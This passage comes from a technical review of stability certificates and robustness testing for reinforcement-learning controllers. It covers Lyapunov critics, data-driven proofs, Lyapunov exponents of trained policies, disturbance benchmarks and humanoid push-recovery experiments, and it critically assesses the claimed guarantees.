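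The trained loop cannot be mean square stable under the definition. The policy draws a force of −10, 0 or 10 N at random, and its output layer gives each force a positive probability in every state, so it sometimes pushes the cart even when the pole is upright and at rest. The pole can stay near upright, but the average squared deviation cannot tend to zero.

### Lyapunov actor-critics

Several of the same researchers had made a stronger claim earlier. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, trained three networks together: a policy, a critic that serves as the Lyapunov function L, and a "disturber" that learns the most damaging disturbance w. The H∞ in the title refers to control methods that limit the gain from a disturbance to the error it causes. Their theorem claims both stability and a bound on this gain if, in the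 long-run average,

L(s(t+1)) − L(s(t)) < η|w(t)| − (α₃ + 1)c(t),

where c is now the tracking error. The condition must hold for every disturbance up to some size, including none.

The inequality cannot hold when w = 0, because the long-run average of its left side is never negative (L cannot fall below zero) and its right side is never positive. Replacing "<" with "≤" would repair the claim of stability without a disturbance, but not the gain bound. A gain relates the total error to the total disturbance, and long-run averages do not determine these totals. After a single push that causes a temporary error, both averages are zero, however large the error was.

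In experiments, Han and colleagues trained the policy on a single cart and pole, with disturbances of at most 5 and actions of up to 20 in the simulator's units. They then applied impulses four to six times the maximum action, with 10 training seeds and 500 test episodes per policy. The pole fell less often under their policy than under a standard RL policy, another adversarially trained policy, and two controllers designed with the plant's model. In a second test, they varied the pole's length from 0.2 to 2.0 (0.5 in training) and the cart's mass from 0.4 to 2.0 (1 in training). The pole never fell for most combinations, although a linear-quadratic controller did better with a short pole and a light cart.

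Later methods changed how the critic learns. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, gave the critic more freedom in shaping L. An "almost Lyapunov" function falls everywhere except on a small set of states. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, let the critic learn from older policies' data, which reduces the number of new trials. They report better performance on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. *MSACL* (2025) trains on sequences of steps instead of single steps. Its loss rewards a V that shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step over the whole sequence.

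In all these methods, the Lyapunov condition guides training and may well produce better policies, but this does not make the trained critic a certificate. A low loss shows that the condition holds for most samples, which can be weak evidence of stability, as the thin strip example shows. Calling the result a "guarantee" is justified only if a further argument covers the states between the samples, or if the claim is about a failure rate under the sampled conditions.

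*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) loosely describes dV/dt ≤ ε on recorded data, with ε positive, as a certificate of input-to-state stability (ISS). That inequality allows V to grow at the rate ε forever, whereas Sontag's condition for ISS requires V to fall once the state is large relative to the disturbance.

### Proving stability for every plant that fits the data

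If an engineer can bound the noise in the data, the data can support a worst-case proof of stability. The engineer determines which plants could have produced the data and proves stability for all of them.

For example, a plant might follow x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + d(t), where a is unknown and |d| is at most 0.1. With u = 0, the state moves from 1 to 2.05 in one test and from −1 to −1.96 in another. The first test puts a between 1.95 and 2.15, and the second puts it between 1.86 and 2.06, so a must lie between 1.95 and 2.06. The policy u = −1.5x then gives a multiplier between 0.45 and 0.56, so the loop is stable for every a in that range. If disturbances of up to 0.1 continue, the state settles within 0.1/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.23, of zero.

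*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* applies this idea to neural policies. The engineer must know a list of terms, such as x₁, sin x₁ and u, that includes every term in the plant's equations. Only the coefficients are unknown. Fitting them to the data gives an estimated right-hand side f̂, and the true one differs from it by D h(x). The vector h(x) is known and depends on the policy, while D is a matrix that contains the unknown noise in all the samples. If the norm of D is at most r, V falls for every plant consistent with the data when

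2∇V · f̂ + αr²|∇V|² + |h(x)|²/α < 0

for some α > 0. The last two terms are at least 2r|∇V||h(x)|, which is twice the most that the error can add to dV/dt. Training adjusts α together with the policy and V, and the solver dReal then checks the inequality over a box.

The noise-robust example is a pendulum 2 m long. The data are 50 measurements of state, torque and rate of change, with an error of at most 0.01 in each rate. dReal verified the condition for angles up to 3.14 radians and velocities up to 2 radians per second, except in a small ball around the upright position. The certified region is a level set of V inside this box.

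An error of 0.01 is 0.2% of the largest acceleration that gravity causes in this pendulum. Keeping the error this small may be hard, because few sensors measure rates of change directly. Computing a rate this accurately from two readings 0.01 seconds apart requires each reading to be accurate to 0.00005.

Bounding only the total noise, as r does, wastes information. The square of r grows in proportion to the number of samples, so in the one-state example with |x| = 1 in every sample, the range for the coefficient a stays 0.2 wide however many samples there are. Intersecting the ranges from individual samples narrowed it to 0.11 after two samples. In the pendulum tests, the proof still succeeded with 1,000 samples, but extra samples made the proof harder.

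The iron ball in a magnetic field, used earlier as an example of a dReal proof, is a test without noise. Its states are the coil's magnetic flux, the air gap and the ball's momentum. The policy keeps the ball at a gap of 7 mm, the verified box extends 1.5 mm to either side, and the voltage may vary by 2 from its steady value. Because the data are exact and the list of terms is complete, the 50 samples fully determine the equations. The example therefore demonstrates training and verification once the plant is known, but not tolerance of uncertainty.

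In both proofs, the separate argument for the small ball around the equilibrium needs an upper bound on the second derivatives of the loop's equations. The program uses the largest value it finds at densely sampled points as this bound, but there could be a larger value between them. The theorem also assumes that no disturbance acts once the policy is running. If the list lacks a term, for example because the rod bends, the set of consistent plants may not include the real one.

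Other methods allow for a disturbance during operation. *Data-Driven Global Stabilization of Unknown Infinite Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that constructs an ISS controller from noisy data for plants with polynomial equations. It notes that these methods suit low-dimensional systems.

### A certificate across repeated trials

ISS can also describe progress from one repetition of a task to the next. In *Input-to-State Stability Certification via Projection Residuals for Koopman Learning Control*, Wu, Cao and Cao (2026) study machines that repeatedly follow the same short path and correct their actions after each attempt.

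A Koopman model predicts a nonlinear plant with linear equations by adding functions of the state as extra variables. For example, the plant

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + x₁(t)²

becomes linear if x₁² counts as a third variable, because x₁² is multiplied by 0.81 at every step. For most plants a finite list of such functions gives only an approximation.

Let E(k) be the largest tracking error in repetition k, after subtracting a planned initial transient. The certificate has the form

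E(k) ≤ λᵏE(0) + W/(1 − λ),

where λ < 1 and W adds up everything that can spoil a correction: prediction errors, varying starting states, errors in the learned effect of the actions, and corrections that the actuator limits rule out. Accurate predictions alone are not enough. If the actions hardly affect the output, a small error in their learned effect can make a correction useless, so the procedure refuses to certify such a case.

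To bound the prediction errors, Wu and colleagues fix the controller and run calibration episodes, each with up to 35 repetitions. They rank the episodes by their largest prediction error and take the value at the 96% mark. If the next episode comes from the same distribution, its largest error stays below this value with at least 96% probability. This guarantee holds with as few as 24 episodes, in which case the bound is the largest error seen. Wu and colleagues simulated 120,000 episodes for each plant, which would be impractical on a physical machine.

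For a simulated servo motor, W is 0.402. The calibrated prediction error contributes 0.111, and the rest comes from the other allowances, including 0.168 for changed conditions, numerical error and extra disturbance. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of those allowances. In a separate run on a Duffing oscillator, the certified limit on the error was 0.178. The error fell below this limit after 4 repetitions, within the guaranteed 15, and never exceeded 0.110 afterwards.

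This certificate covers a fixed number of steps per repetition, after which someone resets the machine, so it does not show that the plant is stable in time. A plant that would diverge if left running can satisfy the certificate, provided the error within each short repetition stays small. If the disturbances change after calibration, the 96% no longer applies, and the engineer needs a separately verified allowance for the change.

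### Errors in the learning process

A learning algorithm can be treated as a dynamical system whose time steps are rounds of learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Pang and Jiang, 2021) treats policy iteration this way for linear plants with quadratic costs. Each round estimates the cost of the current policy and then computes an improved policy from the estimate.

For the doubling plant with cost x² + u², the policy u = −Kx has total cost P x², with

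P = (1 + K²)/(1 − (2 − K)²),

and the improved policy has the gain 2P/(1 + P). Starting from K = 1.5, the next gains are 1.625 and 1.618, which is already the optimum to three decimals.

When the algorithm estimates the cost from noisy data, the numerator and denominator of the next policy's gain, 2P/(1 + P), both contain errors. In the first round, their exact values are 8.67 and 5.33. The next policy stabilises the plant if its gain lies between 1 and 3, so errors below 1.67 in both numbers cannot make the plant unstable, but larger errors can.

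Pang and Jiang prove a general version. Close to the optimum P*, the cost matrix P of round i satisfies

|P(i+1) − P*| ≤ σ|P(i) − P*| + c e,

where σ < 1, c is a constant and e is the largest error in any round. The cost matrix therefore settles within c e/(1 − σ) of the optimum. This is an ISS bound in which learning errors play the part of the disturbance. Their main theorem extends the result to any stabilising initial policy. If the errors are small enough, every policy along the way is stabilising and the final ones are close to optimal. The permitted error depends on the initial policy and on the accuracy required, and the theorem proves only that a positive value exists.

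They use the theorem to show that a method which reuses one data set in every round converges if the data set is large enough. The data come from running a plant with random disturbances under an initial policy that must already stabilise it. Their test plant had three states and was stable on its own, so the initial policy could be to do nothing. They repeated the learning 100 times for each data size, from 200 to a million samples. With enough samples, every policy in every repetition kept the plant stable.

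*Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2020) gives the corresponding result for continuous time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) extends the approach to costs that give more weight to rare bad outcomes. *Convergence and Robustness of Value and Policy Iteration* (2024) considers errors in the estimated plant matrices and also covers value iteration.

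These theorems concern how learning reaches the optimal policy, which Pang and Jiang distinguish from the learned controller's robustness to disturbances in the plant. Even if learning is free of errors, the optimal policy for the doubling plant fails once wear raises the plant's coefficient from 2 to 2.7. In Doyle's problem, more accurate learning can reduce the margin.

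## Tests of trained policies under perturbation

Most policies trained by reinforcement learning have no stability certificate. Engineers test the policies' robustness by experiment, for example by shifting the starting state, adding noise, pushing the robot or changing its load.

### How fast small errors grow

The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a loop amplifies a tiny change in its starting state. Let δ(t) be the distance at time t between two trajectories of the same undisturbed loop. The exponent is the limit of

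(1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0)),

where δ(0) first shrinks to zero and t then grows without bound. The distance therefore behaves roughly like δ(0)e^(λt), where λ is the exponent. Neighbouring trajectories converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. Despite the name, nobody needs a Lyapunov function to compute it.

In a small example, the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) has a policy that always acts at full strength, with u = −1 for positive x and u = 1 otherwise. A state between −1 and 1 stays in that range forever, but each step doubles the distance between two states of the same sign.

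| Step | First trajectory | Second trajectory | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.1984 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | −0.2 | −0.1744 | 0.0256 |
| 12 | −0.2 | 0.2096 | 0.41 |
| 13 | 0.6 | −0.5808 | 1.18 |

The Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or 0.69 per step. Its reciprocal is the Lyapunov time, which *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes as the horizon beyond which predictions lose their meaning. Measuring the starting state more precisely extends that horizon only slightly. Here, a tenfold gain in accuracy adds 3.3 steps.

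The distance stops growing once it is about as large as the range of the motion. Comparing only the start and end of a 1,000-step run would therefore give an exponent of about 0.009 instead of 0.69. To avoid this error, an estimate proceeds in short stretches:

1. Start a second trajectory at a small distance ε from the first.
2. Run both for k steps, measure their distance and record ln(distance/ε).
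3. Move the second trajectory back to distance ε from the first, keeping the direction between them, and repeat.

The average of the recorded logarithms, divided by k, estimates the exponent.

Chaotic motion stays bounded while neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially, and it can earn a high reward. If the example gives one point for every step with |x| ≤ 1, both trajectories in the table get a perfect score. Even with a cost of x², almost every starting state leads to the same long-run average, 1/3, although nobody can predict the state far ahead.

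Chaos can still make a loop vulnerable to disturbances. The example's state wanders over the whole interval, so it keeps returning to points where a small disturbance can push it out. A constant disturbance of 0.01 pushes it out after about 200 steps on average, and the state then grows without limit. A loop with a negative Lyapunov exponent can also be vulnerable. Sontag's first loop has an exponent of −1 when undisturbed but diverges under a constant disturbance of 1.

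### Exponents of trained policies

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) estimates Lyapunov exponents for three algorithms on seven simulated tasks. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, are actor-critic methods. The third, Dreamer V3, learns a model of the plant and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. Some of the tasks use a walker or a cheetah, which are two-legged robots that move in a vertical plane and have 18 state variables each. The other tasks have four state variables each.

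For each algorithm and task, the study trained three policies with different random seeds and ran each from 20 starting states for 1,000 steps. It tracked one perturbation of size 0.0001 per state variable, rescaling the perturbations every 10 steps and keeping them at right angles to one another. This gives the full set of Lyapunov exponents, the largest of which is called the maximal Lyapunov exponent.

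| Tasks | SAC | TD3 | Dreamer V3 | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, cart-pole balance, cart-pole swing-up | Negative | Negative | Positive | Zero |
| Walker stand, walk and run; cheetah run | Positive | Positive | Positive | Zero |

In 15 of the 21 combinations of algorithm and task, the trained policy amplified small errors, while the uncontrolled plant did not. However, leaving the plant uncontrolled earned far less reward. An uncontrolled pole falls over, so its zero exponent mostly describes the pole after it has fallen.

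Wherever the maximal exponent was positive, the sum of all exponents was negative. Young and Pugeault take this combination as the sign of bounded, chaotic motion, but a negative sum means only that volumes in state space shrink. The loop with multipliers 1.01 and 0.1 from the previous section also has a negative sum, and almost all its trajectories diverge. Evidence that the motion stays bounded has to come from the trajectories. Dreamer V3's trajectories on the cart-pole kept circling in a region of high reward.

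Dreamer V3's highest exponent, 0.169, was on the standing task, where it scored 973 out of a possible 1,000. At that rate, an error of 0.0001 takes about 55 steps to grow to about 1. A policy can score well despite this because rewards usually depend on only a few state variables. The reward for a walking humanoid in the same suite, for instance, depends on the height, angle and speed of the torso, which means that many different leg movements score equally well.

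On the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward was also chaotic. Changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made SAC's trajectories separate clearly after 50 steps, and the total reward varied significantly. Individual runs can therefore score poorly even when the average reward is high. On the three simpler tasks, the rewards converged after a small change, including for Dreamer V3, whose states did not converge.

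To reduce the exponents, Young and Pugeault changed Dreamer V3's training. Its learned model is stochastic, so it can produce several futures from the same state. They generated three and added their variance to the training loss, which penalises policies whose futures spread apart. They then tested the policies by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to every measurement.

| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, regularised | Reward, standard | Reward, regularised | Effect on reward under noise |
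|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 | Not reported |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 | Better |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 | Better |
| Walker stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 | Similar |
| Walker walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 | Better |
| Walker run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 | Better |
| Cheetah run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 | Similar |

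The exponent fell on six tasks but became negative on only one. It also did not predict which policies would handle noise better. Among the six tasks with noise results, the exponent fell most on walker stand, where the reward under noise hardly changed. On cart-pole swing-up the exponent rose, yet the policy handled noise better. The new training term evidently helps, but these results don't show that it helps by lowering the exponent.

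### Retraining and analysing finished policies

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) train a finished policy a second time. They run it from 128 starting states and select the run with the highest reward. The policy then earns a new reward for staying close to that run and moving along it. This reward includes all measured variables, even those absent from the original reward.

For policies trained with SAC, the exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56. On the humanoid walking task, the exponent dropped from 0.192 to 0.003, while the original reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940, because the robot fell less often. For policies trained with PPO, the exponents fell by factors of only 1.3 to 3.2 on five tasks. On the sixth task, walker walk, the exponent rose and the reward fell from 961 to 904.

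All the retrained exponents are still positive, but the smallest may not indicate chaos. If one robot walks slightly faster than another, the distance between them grows linearly with time, not exponentially. Over 1,000 steps, this linear growth can look like an exponent of ln(1000)/1000, or about 0.007. A low exponent also doesn't mean that a policy performs well. PPO never learned to make the humanoid walk and scored 28 out of 1,000, yet its exponent was 0.012, a sixteenth of the exponent for the SAC policy that did walk.

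A single average exponent also hides differences between starting states. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) compute how fast small differences in the starting state grow over a fixed number of steps, for each point of a grid. They also simulate many random starts and record where the trajectories end. These tests revealed "trap" states in policies that looked successful by reward alone. If no starting state in a convex region has a growth rate above σ, two trajectories from that region are at most e^(σT) times their initial distance apart after T steps, but values computed on a grid do not prove that condition for the states between grid points.

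Policies that must reach and hold a fixed orientation or position can be locally stable after a small correction. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, analysed 39 such policies, trained with four algorithms. Training did not ensure the goal was an equilibrium, so they subtracted the network's output at the goal from its output everywhere. They kept only loops that passed a numerical test of local stability. The largest eigenvalue magnitude among the loops they evaluated was 0.873, corresponding to an exponent of −0.14 at the goal.

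Tariq and colleagues then estimated each policy's region of attraction. If engineers identify an actuator fault, such as a motor that delivers a scaled version of its command, they can recompute the region without retraining the policy and decide whether it is still usable. The researchers verified the regions rigorously only for rotations in a plane. For the other systems, they relied on sampling and a search for counterexamples. In simulations of a small satellite and an underwater vehicle, no trajectory that started in an estimated region left it.

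### Benchmarks with injected disturbances

Comparing how policies handle disturbances requires testing them all under the same ones. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, an open simulator for this purpose, with a cart-pole and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions. It can add white noise, a step (a sudden, lasting change) or a short impulse to the actions or measurements, apply outside forces, and vary masses and lengths.

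One robustness test varied the length of the pole in a cart-pole system and the noise on its action. Controllers that used a model, even an inexact one, were less affected than standard RL by changes in pole length, but they handled noise no better. RAP, which trains a policy against a population of learned adversaries, was robust to the action noise it had trained against but less robust to changes in pole length.

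Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, testing PPO, SAC, RAP and RARL, which trains against a single adversary, on the cart-pole. Each test had 25 episodes of up to 250 steps, all from the same starting state. The policies coped much better with disturbances to their actions than with forces on the pole or, in most cases, measurement errors. PPO's score stayed almost ideal under a constant action error of up to 5 N. Measurement errors that lasted only two steps did little harm even when they were very large, but periodic ones soon made every policy fail. RAP and RARL, the two methods designed for robustness, did not consistently beat PPO and SAC.

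Small differences in these scores mean little, because the score divides each episode's return by its length. Glossop (2022) notes in a blog post on the same kind of test, *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, that SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed sooner. RARL ranks first under white noise on the actions in the post, but RAP ranks first in the paper.

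Domain randomisation, which draws new plant parameters at random for each training episode, had a much clearer effect. The nominal pole length is 0.5, and the ranges are 0.3 to 0.7 (narrow), 0.1 to 1 (medium) and 0.1 to 3 (wide). The masses vary as well. The table gives the root-mean-square error of PPO policies.

| Test | No randomisation | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal plant | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
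| Length and masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Length and masses × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Noise on measurements and actions | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Random force on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the parameters by 1.5 gives a length of 0.75, which is outside the narrow range but inside the other two. The error falls sharply from the narrow range to the next wider one. Multiplying by 8 puts the length outside all three ranges, and no policy does well, although the policy trained without randomisation has a smaller error than at 1.5, possibly because a longer pole falls more slowly. Randomised training also helped against forces, even though it had not included them.

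This success did not carry over fully to the quadrotor, where domain randomisation had no clear advantage. Adding white noise during training usually made the cart-pole results worse. Training against an adversary involved a trade-off. With one setting of RARL, the error under a random force was 8.1, compared with 20.1 for PPO, but the error without disturbance was 3.0, compared with 0.2 for PPO.

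Newer benchmarks cover more complicated plants. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) can disturb the measured state, action, reward and dynamics, on tasks as complex as humanoid control. *ThorArena* (2026) applies outside forces to humanoid policies while they follow recorded human movements. On its hardest task, pushing a chair, the survival rates of three of the policies fell to between 73% and 81% of episodes.

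A policy can survive an episode and still exceed the plant's limits. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy trained on a linear model of a cart-pole also stabilised a more detailed simulation, but the cart went past its 0.2 m limit.

### Predicting thresholds for a real plant

*Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) replaces a trained network with a polynomial with linear and quadratic terms. A Lyapunov analysis of the resulting loop gives critical thresholds for the plant's physical parameters, so an engineer can estimate before hardware tests which parameter changes the policy should survive. The network was trained in a detailed simulation and ran on the real plant without further training. Experiments over a wide range of states and parameters agreed with the analysis.

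Such an analysis proves stability only for the polynomial, which differs from the network. Suppose the polynomial for the doubling plant is −1.5x, which predicts instability once the plant's coefficient reaches 2.5. If the network's action differs from this by up to 0.1, the difference acts like a disturbance. At the nominal coefficient of 2, the state is then guaranteed only to settle within 0.2 of zero, and at 2.4 this bound grows to 1. The approximation error therefore matters most near the predicted threshold. Without a bound on that error, agreement with experiments supports the prediction for the tested conditions but does not prove it.

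### Pushes, payloads and slopes

Reports on humanoid robots now often state which disturbances a learned controller withstood. In *Booster Lab* (2026), a real robot stayed on its feet after hits from a 10 kg ball released at a height of 1.3 m. The report estimates the impulse (force multiplied by duration) at up to about 50 newton-seconds. This equals the ball's entire momentum after a 1.3 m fall, so the robot received that much only if the hit stopped the ball completely.

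The strength of a push depends on its duration as well as its force. In *RecoverFormer* (2026), a simulated 35 kg humanoid recovered from every push of up to 100 N and from more than 68% of pushes of 250 to 300 N. Each push lasted 0.1 seconds, so even the strongest delivered only 30 newton-seconds. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), another simulated humanoid braced itself with its hands when the push reached 300 N. It also stood up from squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying in 93.4% of 10,000 trials. Those trials tested recovery from unusual starting states, not resistance to pushes.

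Other tests change the load slowly. In *PushMimic* (2026), a real humanoid pushed a 10 kg box on a treadmill while people added weights to the box. In another test, the treadmill tilted from level to 12.6 degrees over 46 seconds, which adds about 21 N to the force needed to hold the box. The robot also pushed for 8.5 minutes without falling. If falls occur at a constant average rate, this run alone cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of one fall every three minutes.

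Hardware tests usually include few trials. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work on controlled falling often reported only several runs. In representative runs, the humanoid in *FORGE* (2026) recovered from a 30 N push on the wrist and from a 50 cm drag of its body. In a separate payload task, it succeeded in all 20 trials without a load and in 18 of 20 with a 2 kg load. By the sampling bound, the true failure rates could be as high as 14% and 28%, respectively, so the results do not establish that the payload made any difference. The robot could also fail such a task without losing its balance.

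In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a learned drone policy recovered from pushes far beyond those in its training. The tests were run in simulation with a measurement delay of 20 milliseconds, and each run lasted only five seconds.

In *Hold Before You Step*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) tested a conventional controller more strictly. They registered their criteria before the runs and used a load cell to measure force on the real robot. With the added balance controller and steps disabled, the largest sideways push that the robot withstood had a median of 69 N over 12 blocks of trials. Without the balance controller, the robot withstood no push in any block.

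Kim and colleagues also varied the delay separately from the push. In a simple pendulum model, a delay of L seconds in the controller's response multiplies the largest push the robot can withstand without stepping by e^(−3.79L), a reduction of 3.7% for every 10 milliseconds. The initial reduction in simulation agreed with this rate. Near the limit, the simulated robot held its stance in 10 of 12 pushes with a delay of either 0 or 10 milliseconds, but in only 3 of 12 with 20 milliseconds. A push test at one delay is therefore weak evidence of how the same robot would perform with a slower sensor.

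Hardware tests have the advantage of combining delay, friction, bending and sensor noise without anyone having to model them. A single fall disproves a claim that the robot withstands a given push, while a success is evidence only for the conditions and duration tested.

The figures above do not measure failure rates in everyday service. Estimating such a rate would require records of operating hours, loads and surroundings as well as falls, because a list of accidents does not show how often robots ran without one. Under the sampling bound, it would take about 3,000 hours without a fall to show that a robot falls less than once per 1,000 hours, and any change to the policy would restart the count.
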